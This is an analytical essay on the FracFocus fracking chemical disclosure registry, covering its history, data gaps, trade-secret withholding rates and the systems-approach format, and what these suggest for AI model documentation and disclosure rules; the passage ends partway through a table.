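# What the fracking chemical disclosure registry teaches about AI transparency rules

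## Fracking fluid, AI documentation and what a disclosure rule must specify

FracFocus is the online registry where US oil and gas companies list the chemicals they inject into wells during hydraulic fracturing, or fracking. The Ground Water Protection Council, an association of state agencies, has run it since 2011. Filing was voluntary at first, but many states later made it compulsory. Each form covers one fracturing job at one well. There are now enough forms and studies of them to judge how well this kind of transparency rule works.

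AI developers also publish documents about their models, some voluntarily and some because the law requires it. These documents are newer than fracking disclosures, and there is much less evidence about what they achieve. But legislators writing AI disclosure rules face choices that state oil and gas regulators made years ago, such as how much a company may keep secret and whether anyone checks what it files.

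### What goes down the well

Fracking cracks rock that holds oil or gas too tightly for it to flow out by itself. The operator, the company that runs the well, has fluid pumped in at a pressure high enough to fracture the rock. Most of the fluid is water, and most of the rest is proppant, usually sand, whose grains hold the cracks open once the pressure drops. The remaining 0.5 to 2% is chemicals. The recipe varies with the geology, but FracFocus' *What Is Fracturing Fluid Made Of?* gives a generalised one: 85.02% water, 14.20% proppant and 0.78% everything else. Gellant, which thickens the water so that it carries the sand, makes up 0.5% of the total. Biocide, which kills bacteria that produce corrosive by-products, makes up 0.001%. The other chemicals, including acids, friction reducers and corrosion inhibitors, each fall between those two amounts.

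Even small percentages can represent large quantities, because fracking jobs use so much fluid. *Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids* (Underhill, Allison and colleagues, 2023) puts the median job of 2022 at 16 million gallons of water and about 155 million pounds of fluid in all. Ethylene glycol, a main constituent of antifreeze, had a median share of 0.004%, or 6,036 pounds per job by the paper's calculation. At that job size, a chemical share of 0.5 to 2% weighs between about 780,000 and 3.1 million pounds. The median job of 2014 used less than a sixth as much water, so the same percentage on a form from that year represents a far smaller quantity, and readers need the total volume as well as the percentage to work out how much was used.

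The mass of this material doesn't determine how much of it reaches people, though, and the two sides disagree about how much ever could. Halliburton (2014), the largest US supplier of fracturing fluids and so an interested party, argued that fluid could not plausibly rise through thousands of feet of rock into an aquifer. A federal advisory panel that wanted much fuller disclosure agreed that this was unlikely. The more worrying routes are surface spills, faulty well casings and badly treated wastewater. Underhill and colleagues cite a 2016 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assessment that found evidence that fracking could affect drinking water in these ways.

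Disclosure has a practical use however that argument is settled, because anyone investigating a homeowner's complaint of tainted water needs to know what to test for. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Hydraulic Fracturing and Safe Drinking Water Act Regulatory Issues* (2015), well owners and state regulators typically did not know which chemicals to look for, which made some investigations difficult.

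### Additives, ingredients and CAS numbers

An additive is a commercial product that goes into the fluid to do a job, such as reducing friction. An ingredient is a single chemical inside that product, and one additive may contain many. A state could say it had a "chemical disclosure" law whichever of the two it required companies to disclose, so the term covered very different rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Hydraulic Fracturing* recorded that in 2012 West Virginia required only a list of additives, while Colorado required each ingredient and its maximum concentration.

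Names are a poor way to identify ingredients because one chemical can have several. Naphthalene, for example, is also called "white tar". The usual solution is the CAS number. CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, assigns one to each substance in its registry of more than 290 million. The number has up to ten digits in three parts, and the last digit is a check digit, calculated from the others. The biocide glutaraldehyde, for example, is 111-30-8. The digits before the 8, read from right to left (0, 3, 1, 1, 1), are multiplied by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and added together. The total is 0 + 6 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 18, which ends in 8, matching the check digit. Software can therefore catch many typing errors without looking anything up.

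The US Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's draft *Task Force Report on FracFocus 2.0* (2014) noted that the registry's software checked the format of a CAS number but not whether it matched the chemical name beside it. The software therefore couldn't catch a valid number attached to the wrong chemical. Some CAS numbers also cover a whole family of molecules. *WFN12 Trip 2 Proposed Hydraulic Fracturing Fluid Additives* (2025), the gas operator CNX's ingredient list for a planned job, has a single entry for branched and linear alkanes with 12 to 26 carbon atoms.

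The same list helps explain why suppliers worry. It puts those alkanes and an acrylamide copolymer at 0.04846% of the fluid each, which suggests but doesn't prove that both came from one product in equal parts. Halliburton argued that competitors could work out trade secrets from published lists unless it left out certain key ingredients.

The operator often can't fill the gap because it doesn't have the recipe either. An additive's manufacturer knows what is in it, but the product may then pass through a vendor and the service company that does the pumping before the operator files a form for the finished job. Underhill and colleagues point out that these suppliers decide what counts as a trade secret, while operators do the reporting and often don't, or can't, fully know what they are reporting. Operators told the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board that their suppliers demanded secrecy.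 As of 2012, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas all excused operators from listing chemicals that their suppliers had not disclosed to them.

So an operator can file a form that is honest but incomplete. The form can also omit substances in the water, because companies increasingly reuse fluid recovered from earlier wells, and in 2014 the registry did not collect information on what was dissolved in it.

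### Why disclosure fell to the states

The Safe Drinking Water Act, the federal law on injecting fluids underground, was the obvious basis for a national rule, but the EPA had not applied it to fracking. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that fracking for coalbed methane in Alabama counted as underground injection, which meant the EPA might have to regulate fracking everywhere. The agency studied coalbed wells and concluded in 2004 that the threat to drinking water was small, except where companies used diesel fuel.

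Congress then settled the question in Section 322 of *Public Law 109–58* (2005), which excluded fluids and proppants used in fracking, "other than diesel fuels", from the definition of "underground injection". Even the diesel exception had little effect. The EPA issued its permitting guidance only in 2014, and the Congressional Research Service reported that the agency had received no permit applications by mid-2015. Yet congressional investigators had found that companies injected over 32 million gallons of diesel, or fluids containing it, between 2005 and 2009.

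The 2005 exemption removed the federal permit system that could most easily have led to a national disclosure duty. It did not remove an existing disclosure duty or stop anyone from publishing a list of chemicals. Other federal laws required only partial disclosure. Workplace rules, for example, required safety data sheets only for chemicals hazardous to workers, and did not require CAS numbers. In 2013, the Congressional Research Service found that no federal law required disclosure of a fracturing fluid's detailed composition.

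Representative Diana DeGette of Colorado has tried to reverse the exemption since 2008. Most of her bills are called the Fracturing Responsibility and Awareness of Chemicals Act, or FRAC Act. The news organisation ProPublica lists House versions from 2008, 2009, 2013 and 2015. Each went to a subcommittee, and none became law. The Interstate Oil and Gas Compact Commission, an association of oil-producing states, maintained that state regulation was sufficient.

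The most recent text, the U.S. Congress' *Fracturing Responsibility and Awareness of Chemicals Act of 2025* (2025), would repeal the exemption and require companies to disclose CAS numbers both before fracking starts and within 30 days of its end, with the disclosures posted online. It would not force companies to publish "proprietary chemical formulas". The bill seems to distinguish between naming a chemical and disclosing a formula, but its clause on medical emergencies makes that distinction less clear by letting doctors demand "the specific chemical identity of a trade secret chemical". If doctors need a special right to that identity, the public list presumably may not include it.

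### The AI documents

NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes the main voluntary formats for documenting AI. A model card gives an AI model's purpose, its performance on chosen measures, its training and evaluation data, and its limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. A system card covers a whole deployed system, which may combine several models. The term now mostly means a long document, focused on safety tests and safeguards, that a developer publishes at release.

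A training-data summary is a public description of the data behind a model, and California and the European Union now require one. An incident report notifies an authority after an AI system has caused serious harm or nearly done so. Some developers publish a safety framework, which describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks from their models.

In 2024 NTIA found that model cards and similar documents varied too much in breadth and depth for readers to compare models meaningfully. It was also hard to tell whether the developer had hidden a missing detail or did not know it. FracFocus forms have the same problem.

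No published study seems to have compared FracFocus with AI documentation, so any lesson drawn from one for the other is an inference. The two subjects also differ in kind. Glutaraldehyde is the same substance in every well, and a laboratory can test a water sample for it. Training data has no widely used equivalent of the CAS number. Meta's 2023 model card for LLaMA listed the training data by percentage, much like a fluid recipe, with 67% from a web collection called CCNet and 4.5% from the code-sharing site GitHub. But "GitHub" doesn't identify the contents the way a CAS number identifies a chemical, and a list of sources is a weak guide to how the model will behave.

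Fracking also differs from AI in scale. Companies carried out 12,797 fracturing jobs in 2022, each of which could be reported on the same short form, whereas an AI developer releases comparatively few models and writes a long document for each. Perhaps the most important difference is that an AI developer may not know what its model can do, even though it usually knows how it made the model. A reporting rule can't fix that unless someone tests the model. When a fracking operator doesn't know a recipe that its supplier knows, a rule can require the supplier to report it.

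### Seven questions for any disclosure rule

The Congressional Research Service sorted state fracking rules by who must disclose, what they must disclose, what protection trade secrets get, and when disclosure is due. These categories cover most of what a legislature writes down but omit much of what determines whether the disclosures are useful, so the list below is longer. Its questions apply to both wells and AI models.

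1. Who must report? The duty can fall on the company closest to the public or on the one that holds the information. In fracking these are often different companies. A firm that builds a product on another developer's AI model is in something like the operator's position.

2. What must they report, and when? A list of products is much less informative than a list of ingredients. Timing changes the use of either one: a landowner who learns the chemicals before fracking starts can test the water first and have a baseline for comparison.

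3. In what format? In 2014 the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board found that some FracFocus forms ran several CAS numbers together in one unbroken string, which caused trouble for researchers extracting the data. The information was public, but not in a form that a computer could readily use.

4. Who may withhold information, and who decides whether the claim is good? New Mexico's rule in 2012 simply did not require companies to report trade secrets, and apparently left it to them to say what those were. Texas also let companies withhold first, but allowed certain landowners and others to challenge a claim before the state attorney general.

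5. Who checks? The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board wanted an independent audit that would compare the operator's field records with the service company's field ticket, the ticket with the service company's final report, and then test the accuracy of the entry in FracFocus. An error can creep in at any of these steps, and software that looks only at the finished form will miss most of them.

6. Who can search the result? A resident may want one well. A researcher who wants to know where companies use a particular chemical needs every form at once.

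7. What follows from a false or missing report? ProPublica's *Fracking Chemical Disclosure Rules* describes one state where a person who falsely certifies a trade secret commits perjury and could go to prison. A missing form is harder to punish, because somebody has to notice that it is missing, and for that the regulator needs its own list of the wells that companies have fractured.

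## The voluntary registry and its adoption by the states, 2011 to 2015

### Who built it and who paid

The Ground Water Protection Council (GWPC) and the Interstate Oil and Gas Compact Commission (IOGCC), a body of oil and gas state governors and their appointees, created FracFocus. The Railroad Commission of Texas, the state's oil and gas regulator, announced their plan in October 2010 in a press release, *National Groups to Coordinate Hydraulic Fracturing Chemical Registry* (2010). In December, three industry associations pledged broad participation (*ANGA, IPAA, AXPC Endorse State-Based Registry for Disclosure of Hydraulic Fracturing Chemicals*, 2010). The site opened on 11 April 2011. Van Ryan's *Hydraulic Fracturing Information Online* (2011) introduced it the same day on the website of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade group.

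The registry had both public and private funding. The City Wire's *Fracking hazards obscured in failure to disclose wells*, a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation from August 2012, reports that the US Energy Department granted GWPC $3.84 million between 2009 and 2011, about $1.5 million of which went into developing the website. The American Petroleum Institute and America's Natural Gas Alliance covered part of the running costs. GWPC's director, Mike Paque, was "unapologetic" about the industry funding because the industry benefited greatly from the site.

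Some of that benefit was political. Bills to require disclosure under federal law were before Congress when the site opened, and Wiseman's *The Private Role in Public Fracturing Disclosure and Regulation* suggests that the threat of federal intervention helped push companies and state regulators to act first. Oil executives told Bloomberg that FracFocus helped remove the need for new federal oversight, and GWPC opposed federal regulation of fracking. In a launch statement published by the Marcellus Shale Coalition, an industry group, Paque gave a more practical reason, which was that the lack of a uniform system had been an obstacle to disclosure. A company that worked in several states and feared a federal mandate had both reasons to want one common form.

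### Why states wrote it into law

Six states had some kind of chemical disclosure rule when FracFocus opened. These ranged from requiring an inventory at the well site to requiring full reporting before and after fracking. Two years later, the Harvard Law School study *Legal Fractures in Chemical Disclosure Laws* (Konschnik, Holden and Shasteen, 2013) counted 18 states with rules, 11 of which directed or allowed companies to file with FracFocus. By December 2015, according to Harvard Law School, 28 states required disclosure and 23 of them sent companies to the registry.

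These states could have built their own databases, but FracFocus already existed and many agencies were short of staff. Konschnik and colleagues thought the staff shortages made it appealing to hand data collection to a third party. Companies lobbied for this too. Dundon, Abkowitz and Camp (2015), in *The real value of FracFocus as a regulatory tool*, describe an industry that wanted to avoid a patchwork of reporting duties. Texas made filing compulsory in 2012 because officials found that, under voluntary reporting, operators were reporting only about half of their fractured wells.

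States gave the FracFocus registry different roles in their disclosure rules. North Dakota required all the information viewable on FracFocus, so the site's designers in effect decided what companies had to disclose by law. Oklahoma let companies file with the state agency instead, and the agency then posted the information on FracFocus. Under Colorado's rule, if by 2013 the public could not sort FracFocus records by area, ingredient, CAS number, period and operator, companies would have to use electronic forms from the state.

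In 2014, the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's task force set out the main arguments for FracFocus. It said the registry had improved disclosure quickly and with a significant degree of uniformity, and could improve further at modest cost. All the task force's members agreed, including a ConocoPhillips executive and the presidents of two environmental groups.

The registry grew quickly while Congress passed no disclosure law. *FracFocus Turns One!* (Green, 2012) reported 130 companies and more than 15,000 wells after a year. By mid-October 2013 there were over 540 companies and 57,000 wells, according to IPEC's conference slides, *FracFocus* (2013).

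The registry was also cheap. The task force's table gives budgets of $527,000, $1.438 million and $1.406 million for 2011 to 2013, or about $54 in total for each of the 62,410 wells it lists for 2013. That excludes companies' own costs and perhaps some of the early federal grant money. The task force suggested a fee of $50 a well as one source of funding. Every 10,000 wells would then have raised $500,000, half of the roughly $1 million annual upkeep.

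### One document per well

The designers of version 1.0 wanted to get it running quickly, and the site was limited as a result. Companies submitted spreadsheets, but the public got PDFs. Visitors looked up a well by its location and opened a document giving the operator, the date of the fracturing job, the volume of water and a table of chemicals. Each well had a separate document, and visitors could not search for every well where companies had used a particular chemical.

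Dan Yates, GWPC's associate director, explained in WHYY's *Transparency about fracking chemicals remains elusive* that the two organisations had agreed to restrict releases to one well at a time so that companies would volunteer the information. The industry did not want a wholesale repository of data. The site's terms of use also restricted sharing and aggregating its data. Yates defended the design as a service for people who lived or worked near a well.

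FracFocus did not always help people who wanted to look up nearby wells. Wendy Leonard of Erie, Colorado, saw a company drilling near her children's school and asked state regulators about wells in the area. They sent her to FracFocus, where she found nothing. A visitor who found no record could not tell whether the company had not yet fractured the well or had fractured it without reporting it.

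SkyTruth, a West Virginia non-profit that monitors industry using satellite images and public data, wanted the whole collection. Its staff estimated that copying the documents by hand would take six years of labour, or about $90,000 at the minimum wage. Instead, Paul Woods, who handled its data, spent about three months writing a program that collected the PDFs every night and turned them into a searchable database. In November 2012, SkyTruth released the contents of more than 27,000 forms, covering jobs from January 2011 to August 2012 (SkyTruth, 2012).

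### What outsiders found in the forms

The database contained many errors. SkyTruth's *Disclaimer* listed missing wells, misspelled names and invalid CAS numbers. It also noted that companies had withheld roughly 21% of ingredient records as proprietary. SkyTruth published the data uncorrected so that others could measure its flaws.

The registry was still useful. SkyTruth's *West Virginia Fracking* (2012) reports a search for diesel fuels, the one class of fracking fluid that still needed a federal permit. It found 448 uses in 12 states, including 278 of kerosene, which SkyTruth called a violation of federal law. The finding deserves some caution because it relied on a draft EPA definition of diesel that appeared only in May 2012, near the end of the period it searched, and some companies may not have considered kerosene a diesel fuel. But only someone with all the forms in one place could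 have asked whether companies were using diesel without permits.

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), which later helped pay for FracFocus, used extracted data to check the Texas filings for July 2012, which covered 868 wells. Anderson (2012), in *A Red Flag On Disclosure Of Hydraulic Fracturing Chemicals*, reported that 29% of the CAS numbers on those forms did not exist in the official registry, so readers could not have used them to look up the chemicals' toxicity.

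The 29% figure may somewhat overstate the companies' errors, since Anderson acknowledged that extracting data from PDFs could introduce mistakes. One likely source is the PDFs that ran several CAS numbers together, because a program reading them could record a number that no company had entered. It is unknown how many of the errors arose this way. The registry's format would be partly to blame for any that did, but the data would be no more useful to the public.

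### The Harvard study and the reply

Konschnik and colleagues used SkyTruth's database as a starting point for the best-known criticism of FracFocus, published in April 2013. They thought a central online registry was a promising idea, but they objected to states treating a filing on FracFocus as compliance with the law when the registry could not establish compliance. Some headlines suggested a broader criticism.

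States set deadlines for companies to file the form, commonly 30 or 60 days after completing a well, and had penalties for missing them. North Dakota could fine a company up to $12,500 a day. But of the states relying on FracFocus, only Texas required companies to send the state a copy of the form. According to the study, the other states got no notice when a company filed a form. An official would have had to search for the well every day until the form appeared, and even then the form would not show when the company had submitted it.

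The study's second objection concerned content. The standard form did not match the state rules behind it:

- Montana required the actual concentration of each chemical, but the form asked for the maximum.
- Ohio required the source of any recycled water, and the form had no place for it.
- Texas required contact details for any business claiming a trade secret, and the form had no place for those either.

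The form also carried a note that its information came from suppliers' safety data sheets, which list only chemicals hazardous to workers. But several states required companies to disclose every chemical they intentionally added. As a result, some Texas operators reported that a product called Clay-Max contained choline chloride, while others reported only that it had no hazardous ingredients.

Nobody at FracFocus reviewed the forms. The software caught invalid dates and coordinates that put a well outside North America, but apparently did not reject a wrong CAS number. An operator who spotted an error could take the form down for up to 90 days to correct it, but if the operator forgot about it, the system deleted it. Konschnik and colleagues concluded that a rational company might decide that regulators did not much value careful reporting.

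The last objection was that companies decided for themselves what to withhold as a trade secret, and nobody checked their claims. The study found products whose contents were secret on one form and public on another. The form for one well listed the ingredient of CLA-Web, a Halliburton clay stabiliser, as "proprietary", while at least six other forms gave the ingredient's name and CAS number. The public had little recourse, because GWPC and the IOGCC considered themselves exempt from public-records laws. Ohio law allowed certain people to challenge a secrecy claim, but it also let operators file with FracFocus instead of the state, which left the state with no record for anyone to request.

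GWPC replied the same day that it did notify states when companies filed, and that state officials then decided whether the filings were on time and followed the rules. The Harvard team added this response to its announcement, Harvard Law School's *Policy Initiative Releases Report on Fracking Chemical Disclosure* (2013). In *Harvard Eco-Activist vs. FracFocus*, a rebuttal for an industry campaign, Krohn (2013) quoted GWPC's president, Stan Belieu, who complained that he knew of no state programme that the researchers had contacted. Krohn added that version 2.0 was about to improve the search tools.

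Dundon and colleagues found that the Harvard study cited only two interviews with state regulators, neither of which seems to have covered the timing of reports. They later surveyed regulators in twenty states, and fourteen responded. Of the nine that answered the question about notification, five called it timely or very timely. The other four chose "other", and several explained that they downloaded the information on their own schedule. No state said it was dissatisfied with the registry overall.

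The survey weakens the timing objection but does not rule it out. It drew only nine answers, and the researchers chose their states from the registry's listings in spring 2014, so the answers describe a later version of the site. Yates gave stronger evidence against the Harvard claim. WITF's *FracFocus upgrades availability of data on oil & gas operations* (2015) reports Yates as saying that state agencies had been able to obtain the data in aggregate since November 2012, five months before the study came out. The study was probably wrong, or out of date, about what states could find out.

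Its other objections are stronger. Dundon and colleagues did not ask regulators about the form itself, which did not match state rules. *FracFocus*, a 2012 report by NRDC, another environmental group, said the form did not include everything the rule required in any state, and the Energy Department's task force repeated the point about concentrations in 2014. One regulator told the survey that trade secrets were the state's job, not FracFocus's. That seems right, but it puts the fault on the states that had sent companies to the registry without setting up their own review.

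GWPC's reply also relied on someone in each state checking. Colorado is a discouraging example. Colorado and Pennsylvania had both required the registry to be searchable by 1 January 2013, and Konschnik and colleagues found that FracFocus missed the deadline. As a result, companies in Colorado also had to send their forms to the state from February. When the researchers asked about this requirement, a spokesperson for the state's oil and gas commission seemed unaware of it.

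### What versions 2.0 and 3.0 fixed

Version 2.0 ran alongside the old format from November 2012 and became the only one on 1 June 2013. Companies now entered their data on the web. Visitors could search by CAS number or by date, and the form had a new heading for ingredients not listed on safety data sheets. The software warned companies if a CAS number was in the wrong format. But a search returned at most 2,000 records, with no indication of which 2,000, and visitors still had to download the PDFs one at a time.

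The new version also blocked SkyTruth's program, first for 24 hours, then for 48, and then permanently. Yates said GWPC was worried about automated searches overloading the site, a reasonable concern for a small operation. GWPC could have solved that problem by publishing the data itself, and Yates agreed that it had the technical means. He said the decision was up to the industry and the states, and that the agreement to release data one well at a time was still in place.

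In February 2014, the task force recommended that FracFocus release its full database, and FracFocus did so in May 2015. The download covered 94,360 wells. Yates estimated that work that had taken "a month or more" would now take ten minutes, and Konschnik called the release a "huge step forward".

The release had a large gap, though. For forms in the version 1.0 format, it gave only header data, such as the well and the date, and no chemicals, as SkyTruth's *At Last* (2015) noted. Open-FF, an independent project that cleans the registry's data, reports that the bulk download still lacks chemical records through May 2013, even though the PDFs exist. It fills the gap with the archive that SkyTruth collected before the ban. *Connecting a huge PDF library with a bulk download* raises the concern that companies may have changed some of those early forms since then, with no record of the change.

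FracFocus also published the data exactly as companies had submitted it. In a comment on *FracFocus Enters the Era of Big Data* (Peltz, 2015), a software developer described trying to convert the ingredient table into a spreadsheet file. Stray tabs and line breaks in the chemical names broke the conversion at about row 205. Many of the people the release was meant to help lacked the developer's ability to fix such errors.

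In February 2015, *Changes coming to FracFocus* (Nicholson and Hodge, 2015) described the plan for version 3.0. The software would detect likely mistakes, including CAS numbers in the wrong format, before a company submitted its form, and visitors would get more search fields. Version 3.0 also offered companies the systems approach, which lists additives and ingredients separately in the hope of reducing trade-secret claims. The new version came into use in 2016.

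Format checks still accept a valid CAS number attached to the wrong substance. Open-FF found five forms that identified the proppant as 50-28-2, the number for estradiol, a human sex hormone, and suspects a prank. Presumably nobody at the company, the registry or the state read the forms, since anyone who read them would have noticed the error.

### More wells reported, but not better forms

Making FracFocus compulsory could have improved both the share of wells with a form and the quality of each form. The evidence that it improved the share is fairly good. Comparing the forms with an independent list of wells is a better measure of that share than counting the wells in the registry, because the count rises every year as long as anyone files at all.

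| Wells or jobs | Period | Share with a form | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal wells in West Virginia | January to August 2011 | about 32% | SkyTruth |
| Horizontal Marcellus Shale wells in Pennsylvania | Drilling began January to June 2011 | 54% | SkyTruth |
| New wells in eight states | April to December 2011 | 47% of all wells, or about 55% of those probably fractured | The City Wire |
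| US fracking jobs | May 2015 | about 95% | Peltz |

The early figures are rough because states often had no list of fractured wells. In West Virginia, SkyTruth used aerial photographs of 19 well sites to estimate how many of the unreported wells companies had fractured. For Pennsylvania, SkyTruth's *Same old song and dance* (2012) matched forms to 734 newly drilled wells and presumed that companies had fractured them all. Bloomberg compared 8,555 forms with 18,158 new wells and estimated that companies had reported 55% of fractured wells. It assumed that companies had fractured 85% of the new wells, the minimum that regulators in each state gave. GWPC's own analysis also found about half, so that estimate is probably right for 2011. The 95% figure for 2015 is less certain because Peltz gave no method for it.

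Even if coverage did rise from about half to nearly all, the law doesn't explain the whole increase. Some companies started late. ConocoPhillips reported only wells that it fractured after April 2011, and Exxon Mobil spent the first half of that year training staff. Peltz noted that operators typically filed even in states that didn't require it. But Concho Resources reported none of its 160 wells in Bloomberg's sample because its executives wanted to see the states' final rules first. Voluntary reporting might have kept growing without a mandate, but it would have been hard to get companies like Concho to take part.

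The contents of the forms show no similar sign of improvement. In 2015, Konschnik and a colleague at Harvard reviewed more than 96,000 forms, expecting legal duties to have made them more complete. Instead, companies withheld 16.5% of ingredient records, up from 11% in an earlier EPA analysis. Part of the rise may be due to version 2.0, which asked for ingredients not listed on safety data sheets. Companies had already been claiming those as trade secrets more often than other ingredients.

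## Trade-secret claims and the reporting format meant to reduce them

The 16.5% in that Harvard review is a share of ingredient records. Other studies of the same registry report that companies keep something secret on more than 80% of forms. Both figures are right, but the registry can look mostly open or mostly secret depending on which one a writer quotes.

### Three ways to measure withholding

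A withholding rate can be a share of forms, of ingredient records or of mass. The share of forms is the proportion of forms on which a company withheld at least one ingredient. The share of ingredient records is the proportion of lines, each normally covering one chemical, that don't identify the chemical. The share of mass is the weight of the withheld substances divided by the weight of everything the companies injected.

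*Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18* (Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi, 2020) analysed 108,137 forms containing 3.8 million ingredient records. Companies marked 18% of the records as proprietary, confidential, a trade secret or not available, but about 89% of the forms were incomplete.

The two rates differ because the forms are long, with about 35 records each on average. If companies withheld 2% of records at random, the chance that all 35 records on a form were public would be 0.98 to the 35th power, or about 0.49. About half of all forms would therefore be missing at least one record.

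Companies withheld 18% of records, yet 11% of forms were complete. Had they withheld records at random, only about one form in a thousand would have been complete, so the withheld records must have been concentrated on some forms. Underhill and colleagues found the same pattern for 2014 to 2022. Companies made no secrecy claim on 17.4% of forms, but withheld between 25% and 50% of the records on about a quarter of forms.

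Two states can have the same share of forms with something withheld but different shares of chemicals withheld. According to figures that FracFocus gave the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board for the second half of 2013, companies withheld something on 83% of forms in both North Dakota and Ohio, but they withheld 13% of chemicals in North Dakota and 23% in Ohio. In Kansas, they withheld something on 57% of forms but only 4% of chemicals.

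The share of forms with a withheld ingredient is the better measure for someone with a tainted well, because the withheld ingredient could be the one in the water. Trickey and colleagues also preferred it because a company can enter something like "surfactant mixture" as a single withheld record, and nobody outside knows how many chemicals that covers. The share of records withheld is therefore probably too low, by an unknown amount. It is still more useful for seeing whether companies are keeping more or fewer things secret, because the share of forms counts a form with one secret the same as a form with twenty.

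Researchers also differ over what counts as withholding. Trickey and colleagues counted invalid CAS numbers as withholding when they calculated their rate for forms, whereas Underhill and colleagues counted only explicit claims. Open-FF's *Holes in FracFocus* (2024) puts explicit claims at 14.0% of all records and separately counts 16,674 records that give a quantity but no CAS number. One company told the task force that its files showed secrecy claims for about 400 of almost 58,000 chemical entries, or 0.7%, and that it couldn't match this to FracFocus's figures. Blank fields that readers took for secrecy claims may explain part of the gap.

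None of these rates includes ingredients that a form omits altogether. Open-FF gives the example of Plexsurf 251E, an additive whose safety data sheet lists three hazardous ingredients that make up at most 46% of the product. If a company copies its list from that sheet, the remaining 54% or more doesn't appear on the form, even as a trade secret.

### More claims and much bigger jobs

The Harvard review is Konschnik and Dayalu's *Hydraulic fracturing chemicals reporting* (2016). Its 11% baseline comes from EPA's *Analysis of Hydraulic Fracturing Fluid Data* (2015), which also found at least one secrecy claim on 70% of forms. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the form changed and different teams produced the two figures. Konschnik and Dayalu also found that differences between state laws seemed to have no effect on how much companies withheld, which is discouraging because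 the states had quite different trade-secret rules.

The share of forms on which companies made at least one secrecy claim continued to rise, from 79.3% in 2014 to 87.5% in 2022, according to Underhill and colleagues. The mass of substances withheld each year rose from 728 million pounds to 2.96 billion over the same period, for a total of 10.4 billion pounds.

The paper describes this as an average yearly increase of 43.7%, which is easy to misread as a compound rate. Compounded at that rate for eight years, 728 million pounds would have grown to about 13 billion by 2022. The actual compound rate was about 19% a year. The growth was also uneven, since the withheld mass fell by almost half between 2014 and 2016 before it began to rise.

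Much of the increase came from the size of the jobs. The first three data columns in the table are Underhill and colleagues' figures, and the last two are calculated by dividing those figures.

| Year | Fracturing jobs | Median job, million pounds | Withheld mass, million pounds | Withheld per job, pounds | Withheld per job as a share of the median job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 27,662 | 25.5 | 728 | 26,300 | 0.10% |
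| 2017 | 13,830 | 87.6 | 580 | 41,900 | 0.05% |
| 2020 | 8,043 | 139.2 | 967 | 120,200 | 0.09% |
| 2022 | 12,797 | 155.5 | 2,962 | 231,500 | 0.15% |

The last column only roughly estimates the withheld share of fluid mass, because it divides an average by a median. It suggests that this share rose by about half between 2014 and 2022, while the withheld mass quadrupled. The share is small enough that a company could truthfully say it had disclosed more than 99% of its fluid by weight and still have withheld every chemical a toxicologist would want to know about.

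Proppants account for most of the remaining increase. They used to be mainly plain sand, but companies now also use ceramics, microbeads and resin-coated grains, which they increasingly claim as proprietary. Because proppants are much heavier than the other ingredients, a few such claims can dominate the total. Underhill and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the yearly mass of withheld substances other than proppants. Multiplying their record counts by their average masses gives about 728 million pounds of these substances in 2014 and 719 million in 2022.

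The proppant claims still matter, since some of the coatings can be toxic. The split is also imprecise because it relies on an optional description field that companies often fill in vaguely. But the data don't show a fourfold increase in secret biocides and solvents, which is what people will probably imagine when they hear that secret fracking chemicals quadrupled.

### How the systems approach works

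The task force wanted companies to disclose every known ingredient, with few if any exceptions. It thought a company should claim a trade secret only if it documented and attested to the claim. It also thought most claims would become unnecessary if companies changed the form's layout.

Trickey and colleagues illustrate the change with HAI-404M, a Halliburton corrosion inhibitor that protects a well's metal parts from acid. On a traditional form, the operator lists HAI-404M together with its ingredients, which include 1-(benzyl)quinolinium chloride, isopropanol and methanol. On a systems-approach form, the operator lists HAI-404M among the additives and puts its ingredients in a separate list with those of every other additive in the job. The public still learns that methanol went down the well, but not which product it was in.

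Underhill and colleagues name methanol among the most common known chemicals in corrosion inhibitors, surfactants and scale inhibitors. If a job uses one of each and reports their chemicals in a combined list, a competitor who sees methanol there can't tell which of the three products contain it, or in what proportions. The task force concluded that a combined list made it extremely difficult to reverse engineer a product.

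The systems approach gives rarer chemicals less protection. If a compound is useful only for preventing corrosion, and the form names only one corrosion inhibitor, a chemist can tell that the compound is in that product. This may partly explain why Halliburton told the task force that it supported the systems approach in general, and used a version of it, but still needed to keep some ingredients secret.

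Other companies expected to do without trade-secret claims. Trellis' *Baker Hughes clues in, reveals formerly secret frack chemicals* reports that Baker Hughes, one of Halliburton's largest competitors, said in 2014 that the format would let it disclose all its ingredients without compromising its formulas. Apache, an operator, said it was moving to a purchasing model that would end its vendors' confidentiality claims. Baker Hughes also had formulas to protect, so its position is fairly good evidence that full disclosure was commercially tolerable for at least some suppliers.

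The format also has a drawback that its supporters said little about. Once the form no longer connects ingredients to products, nobody can use it to compare different companies' accounts of the same product. Open-FF compared traditional forms listing the additive Plexsurf 240e and found at least 40 different versions of its ingredient list. Of the eight most common versions, only one, which appeared on 58 forms, included an alkoxylated alcohol, at 15% of the product. The 2013 Harvard study found the inconsistent secrecy claims for CLA-Web in the same way.

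So the systems approach gives companies less reason to make a bad secrecy claim, but it also makes such a claim harder to catch. Konschnik and Dayalu suggested a compromise in which companies would use the format but states could still demand the ingredient list for a particular product. Regulators could then check secrecy claims if they were willing to, but the public could not.

### What happened when it became the default

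Before 2016, the evidence for the systems approach looked strong. Konschnik and Dayalu found that withholding rates were a quarter as high when companies used this approach. In Trickey and colleagues' data, companies withheld something on 56% of version 2.0 forms that used the systems approach, compared with 91% of traditional forms.

But only 1,036 of the 73,899 version 2.0 forms, about 1.4%, used the systems approach. The companies that filed them had voluntarily chosen a format meant for fuller disclosure. Many had probably already decided to disclose more, and might have withheld less on any form. Because of this selection effect, comparing their forms with the rest mixes the effect of the format with existing differences between the companies.

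Version 3.0 offered a better test. From about April 2016, FracFocus made the systems approach the default, although companies could still choose the traditional form. The share of forms using the systems approach rose from 1.4% to 56%, so the companies using it were much closer to typical.

| Forms | Systems approach: share with something withheld | Traditional: share with something withheld |
|---|---|---|
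| Version 2.0 | 56% | 91% |
| July to September 2016 | 76% | 93% |
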